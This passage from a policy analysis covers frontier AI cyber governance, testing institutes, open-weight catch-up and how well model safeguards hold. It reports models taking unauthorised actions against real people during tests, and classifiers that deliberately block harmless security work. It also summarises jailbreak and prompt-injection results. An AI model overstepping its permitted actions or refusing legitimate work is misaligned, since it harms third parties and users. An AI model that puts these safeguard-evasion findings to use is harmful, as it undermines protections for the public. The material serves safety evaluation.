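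The executive order also deals with the shortage of people to fix flaws. It set up a clearinghouse in which the Treasury, other agencies and industry volunteers coordinate searches for flaws, confirm the findings and decide which fixes are most urgent. This could spare maintainers duplicate reports from different companies. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

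California and New York have passed laws regulating frontier models, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). A bipartisan draft in Congress would create federal rules and temporarily override certain state AI laws. If it passed in that form, some developers could be released from binding state requirements, and the final text would determine whether the federal ones were equally strict.

### What government testers can and cannot do

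The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI can test a model before release if its developer agrees. They can tell the developer what they find, advise their governments and publish results. Their findings do not bind the developer, so even a finding that a model could break into every major browser would not by itself require the developer to delay the release.

In January 2025, the UK government promised to put binding requirements on the few companies that build the most powerful AI systems and to strengthen AISI's role. The new law was to build on companies' voluntary commitments. AISI's strongest evidence on GPT-6 Astra, the Zero Energy results, came almost three months after OpenAI rated and released the model.

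CAISI's position is less clear. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) notes that the June executive order gives the centre no role. CAISI had just announced new testing agreements with companies, but had to take the announcement down while the White House worked on the order. A few weeks later, it was testing GPT-5.6 Sol. It also examined Claude Fable 5's safeguards before the government let that model return. In both cases, CAISI did the technical work, but other officials had the power to act on it.

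In the EU, by contrast, the AI Office can test a model and use the results to demand changes. This makes its tests, and any errors in them, more consequential. If it gave a model too little time or poor tools, for example, it could officially clear a dangerous model.

Government testing can also cause harm. During AISI's tests in July, Claude Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI is now building new network controls and live monitoring. Any institute that tests dangerous abilities needs the same containment as a developer.

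### Who should decide?

Developers know their models best. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, no public exploit test was hard enough for it, so a regulator that needed a score on an approved test would have had no suitable test to use. Developers can also act faster, because they can change a classifier or a user's access within days, while changing the law can take years.

A developer can restrict only its own models. Just Security argues that safeguards work as a strategy only if every model with dangerous abilities has them, which will take regulation and international negotiation. It also reports that European allies with little access to Mythos questioned why a private American company was making decisions that affected their national security. Even if Anthropic had chosen its partners perfectly, those governments would have had no vote on the choice and no way to appeal it.

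A regulator can apply the same rule to every company under its authority and can stop a company that is willing to take the risk. But when American officials acted without published criteria in June, Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the result a "backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, complained that it had no consistent rules. A company that loses market access under such a system may not know what to fix or whom to ask for a review.

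People who want more regulation and people who want less both objected to the secret framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours enforceable rules, argued that a rulebook known only to technology companies can't protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute feared an arbitrary licensing system. Smaller developers worried that customers would prefer "government-approved" closed models, even though the review is voluntary. Publishing the criteria would address much of the complaint about secrecy and some of the concern about arbitrary licensing, but would do less for a small company whose model the government doesn't review.

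Critics also disagree about which part of government should be in charge. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee advanced AI in public, instead of leaving the work "buried inside the national security apparatus". The NSA has more experience of real cyber attacks than most civilian agencies, but it also uses software flaws for spying, so it may have conflicting interests over a model that helps everyone repair them.

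Government review also delays defenders' access to new models. If a 30-day review held up a new model every 11 weeks, roughly OpenAI's pace this autumn, defenders would be waiting for a finished model about 39% of the time. The delay would do little damage while attackers had nothing comparable, but more if they could already download a similar open-weight model.

The EU's Code is a compromise in which companies choose their own tests and tiers but must justify them to a regulator, the AI Office, which can see the evidence and intervene. This keeps technical decisions with the people who know the model and makes it harder to hide a weak test. It still depends on the AI Office having enough experts to spot weak tests, and on companies not setting their tiers so high that no model reaches them.

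The two main American developers have asked for something similar. After the June order, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear legal process, and OpenAI wanted a "repeatable process" for future models. Their support is partly self-interested, since both would benefit from predictable rules, especially if those rules also applied to their competitors. But because of that support, the dispute is mainly about what evidence governments need to stop a release, who may see it and how a company can appeal, and less about whether governments should ever have that power.

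For cyber attacks, the best case for shared rules is in evidence and incident reporting, because a regulator can compare results that competing companies would not show each other. There is also a good case for letting a regulator block a release when a company's own tests show a severe danger and its safeguards are weak. That case is much weaker when officials can't say which ability worries them, as in the published accounts of the Sol request.

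## How well restrictions hold

A restriction is worthwhile only if it prevents attacks or makes them less damaging. These effects are hard to observe because criminals don't report attacks they abandon. Developers and outside testers therefore measure how much work it takes to get forbidden help from a restricted model. They call a successful method a *jailbreak*. A narrow jailbreak unlocks a single task, while a universal one unlocks most or all of the tasks that the safeguards should block.

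AISI found that every system it had tested was vulnerable to some kind of bypass, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). Safeguards can still be useful if breaking them takes a long time and yields little.

### Attacks on Fable 5

Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, has two automated checks for cyber misuse. One reads the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a separate AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. Anthropic expected these classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Its system card reports these tests:

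| Test | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public contest | Claude Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, two narrow jailbreaks, none universal |
| Private contest | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions, no jailbreaks |
| Automated attacker | Fable 5 | Completed 5% of short attack tasks, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |
| AISI | Fable 5 | Forbidden answers to single questions within hours; some multi-step attack work after about two more days |

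The public contest involved less work than the number of attempts suggests. Anthropic estimates that participants spent around 1,000 hours on it, or about 36 seconds per attempt. Five criminals working full time could put in the same hours in five weeks. The two successes were on simpler tasks that could also help defenders.

The private contest adds little evidence. At the public contest's rate of one jailbreak per 50,000 attempts, 2,000 submissions would probably produce none. Even if Fable 5 were ten times easier to jailbreak than the model in the public contest, 2,000 submissions would still produce none about two times in three. Anthropic also acknowledges that participants could not automate their attacks as heavily as a real attacker might, and that identity checks and the short schedule reduced the number of submissions.

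The automated attacker was a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without refusals, which had up to 400 turns per task. Anthropic chose tasks that its older models could usually complete, so that a failure would point to the safeguards rather than a lack of skill. The drop from 57% to 5% is good evidence that Fable 5's safeguards are much stronger than Opus 4.8's. It is weaker evidence about difficult attacks, because many of the tasks were simple, and a more capable attacker might do better.

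AISI's result is the most worrying of the four. Its testers could not reliably get Fable 5 to complete a long attack, but they were still improving their method when the model launched. AISI warns that the time its testers needed is not a fair measure of the safeguards' strength, because they had little time and had to adapt their methods to a new kind of test.

That warning also limits comparison with GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI found a universal jailbreak for that model that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* adds that the jailbreak took six hours of expert work to find, and that a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying OpenAI's fix.

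Other firms mostly tested Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. Trajectory Labs got it to exploit a flaw in Firefox, but needed five days to adapt its method to the launch version of the safeguards. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get help with ransomware and failed.

Another partner, which Anthropic does not name, tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on Fable 5 itself and got no harmful answers to single requests. AISI got such answers within hours, probably because its experts developed a new method. Testing with only known jailbreaks can therefore make safeguards look stronger than they are.

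### Attacks on Astra

GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of OpenAI's jailbreak prompts, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59%. The difference is too large to be explained by chance, since the margins of error are about three and five percentage points. OpenAI tested the models without their classifiers, so the figures cover only one layer of protection.

OpenAI used its own attack programs to generate the prompts. Astra had trained against some of these programs, but half the prompts came from one that OpenAI had kept out of the training. Astra refused 91.5% of the prompts overall, so even if it refused every prompt from the familiar programs, it must have refused at least 83% of the others. Its training evidently helped against unfamiliar attacks too.

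A refusal rate of 91.5% would not stop a patient attacker by itself. If each such prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten would have about a 59% chance of getting through at least once. The other safeguards have to detect the failed attempts and restrict the account before another attempt succeeds. OpenAI's cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, refused less often on the same test, at 79.8% and 87.5%.

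Four private firms attacked Astra with its other safeguards in place. OpenAI showed them which stage had blocked a request, information that ordinary customers can't see. None of the firms found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI judges a jailbreak by how much forbidden help it unlocks and then by whether the model still performs well, because a confused model is of little use to an attacker. The firms may therefore still have obtained some forbidden help.

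OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with writing exploits. The company added protections against them, but was still testing the protections when it released Astra. One part of the search used about 200,000 hours of AI chip time, and some of the attacks could use Astra's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard rules. Few criminals could match that computing power and access, but they need only one method that OpenAI missed.

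Vetting users does not prevent all misuse, because a vetted customer's AI agent may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or document. The testing company Gray Swan tried 1,810 such attacks. With 15 attempts per scenario, it estimated a success rate of 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. The monitor that watches Astra for unauthorised actions may limit the damage, but OpenAI admits that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes.

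### What people found after release

Within days of Fable 5's launch, a researcher claimed to have jailbroken it. Anthropic replied that some of the published answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources (Kovacs, SecurityWeek). The company reviewed recent use of the model and found no evidence that anyone had obtained truly dangerous content.

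The bypass that Amazon's researchers found that month led the US government to stop the model for more than two weeks. Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious the bypass was. On 30 June, Anthropic said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and it set up a programme for researchers to report new jailbreaks.

Anthropic then published a draft scale, developed with its Glasswing partners, that runs from 0 (for information only) to 4 (critical). It combines four scores:

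| Score | What raises it |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak gives attackers help that existing tools can't |
| Breadth | It works on many kinds of attack |
| Ease of use | It takes little skill or effort to turn into an attack |
| Ease of discovery | It is already public or easy to find |

A jailbreak that provides no capability gain gets an overall rating of 0, however easy it is to use. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw before then would have been severe, but it would rate 0 today because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

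This is a sensible way to measure what a jailbreak adds, but it also supports Anthropic's side of the June dispute. Anthropic had found that several weaker models could do everything in the Amazon report, so the bypass would probably get a very low rating. A government might reasonably put more weight on what the bypass suggested about the safeguards, since if one unexpected method worked, others might too.

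### What legitimate users lose

Fable 5 blocks some harmless work deliberately. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups and sets the classifiers to block some low-risk requests as a "safety margin", so that fewer dangerous ones get through:

| Group | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic has better ways to check who is asking |
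| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure programming, installing fixes, studying malware | Allow |

Classifiers can interrupt even benign work by mistake. Anthropic lists the study of malware as benign, but warns in the rules of its Cyber Verification Program that classifiers may interrupt it.

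Anthropic reported at launch that safeguards interrupted less than 5% of Fable 5 sessions. That figure includes blocks on biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model, as well as blocks on real attacks. Still, most of the people affected are probably harmless. If 100 of every million sessions involved a criminal and the safeguards interrupted 4% of all sessions, they would interrupt 40,000 sessions per million, at least 39,900 of them harmless.

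Many of those interruptions cost little, because Opus 4.8 usually answers instead, and Fable 5.2 blocked far fewer requests in early tests.

Vetting can remove much of the remaining burden on security work, as OpenAI's Daybreak Blue results showed, but only for people who can pass it. OpenAI is limiting access in places it considers high-risk, so honest defenders there may be unable to qualify.

Customers also give up some privacy under Anthropic's 30-day data retention. The company promises not to train new models on the data, logs every time an employee looks at it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. A law firm that must not leave client files with outside companies may still be unable to use the model.

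OpenAI handled this differently for the monitor that watches Astra for unauthorised actions. It kept its agreements with customers who want nothing stored, so it can't always explain why it stopped a task. The law firm could keep its files private, but might not learn why a long document review stopped halfway through.

### Why these limits fail for open-weight models

Classifiers, monitoring and account bans work only while the developer controls access to the model. An open-weight model runs on other people's computers, where the developer can't monitor its use or withdraw it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that people who have a model's files can often easily undo its trained refusals too. Open weights also let a hospital run a model without sending patient data to anyone, so preventing open releases would have a downside.

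Moonshot, a Chinese developer, announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 and later released its files under a custom licence, according to TechInformed. A licence gives the company a legal claim against someone who breaks it, but that is unlikely to deter a ransomware gang. In tests by AISI and its American counterpart, the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack a simulated network (CAISI, 2026).

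Developers can also try to keep a model from learning attack skills. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cyberattack material from its training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model.

Removing the material reduced the new model's gain over its predecessor by only 9.5 percentage points, from 57.5 to 48. One likely reason is that much of the skill comes from general programming ability, as Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview. Removing far more material might also make the model less useful to ordinary programmers. Even this small reduction may not last, because people can adapt an open-weight model after its release.

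### How much time a restriction buys

Once an open-weight model matches a restricted one, attackers no longer need the restricted model. AISI estimated how long open models take to catch up by comparing the release dates of open and closed models with similar results. On short cyber tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer network attacks, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months before GLM-5.2. The estimated delay was therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

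AISI considers the network comparison weaker evidence because it uses fewer tests. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true delay may be slightly shorter.

A lead of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. AISI estimated in February that the length of tasks the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months ahead can complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long.

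The table applies AISI's estimate to three closed models:

| Closed model | Announcement, release or system card | Similar open-weight model expected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | August to November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | January to April 2027 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | March to June 2027 |

AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict how quickly open models will match the unusually large advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3's results in July were mixed evidence on this. It completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete it, in April. But Kimi K3 achieved code execution on none of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the strongest models did so on 20 on average. The Decoder concluded that the results fit AISI's estimate.

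Kimi K3.1 Pro may have closed much of the gap in exploit writing. It scored 81% on a hacking test that may be ExploitBench, since the 33% that The Next Web gives for the previous model is close to the 32% that CAISI measured for Kimi K3 on ExploitBench. If so, K3.1 Pro's score is above Mythos Preview's 69% and close to the 78% that Mythos 5 scored in June, although the number of attempts may differ. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) dates the release of K3.1 Pro's files to 4 November, almost seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and about five months after it launched Mythos 5.

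Defenders can't spend all of this time looking for flaws. Suppose maintainers take two weeks to fix a flaw and their customers take another six to install the fix. Defenders would then have about nine weeks of a four-month head start, or 22 weeks of a seven-month one, to find flaws early enough to protect people before it ends.

Staged access shortens the head start further. A volunteer who first got access to Astra in early November would have two to five months before a similar open-weight model was expected. Everyone would have less time if a rival released an equally strong model with weak safeguards, or if someone published a universal jailbreak for Astra.

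Once attackers can download a comparable model, blocking the same abilities in other models mostly hurts defenders. The blocks may still stop amateurs who can't run a large model themselves, but AISI estimates that a long network attack with GLM-5.2 costs $46, which suggests that cost will not stop many others. Developers could then allow more of the work that free models can already do. Anthropic follows part of this principle, since it wants Fable 5 to be able to find flaws that many widely available models can also find.
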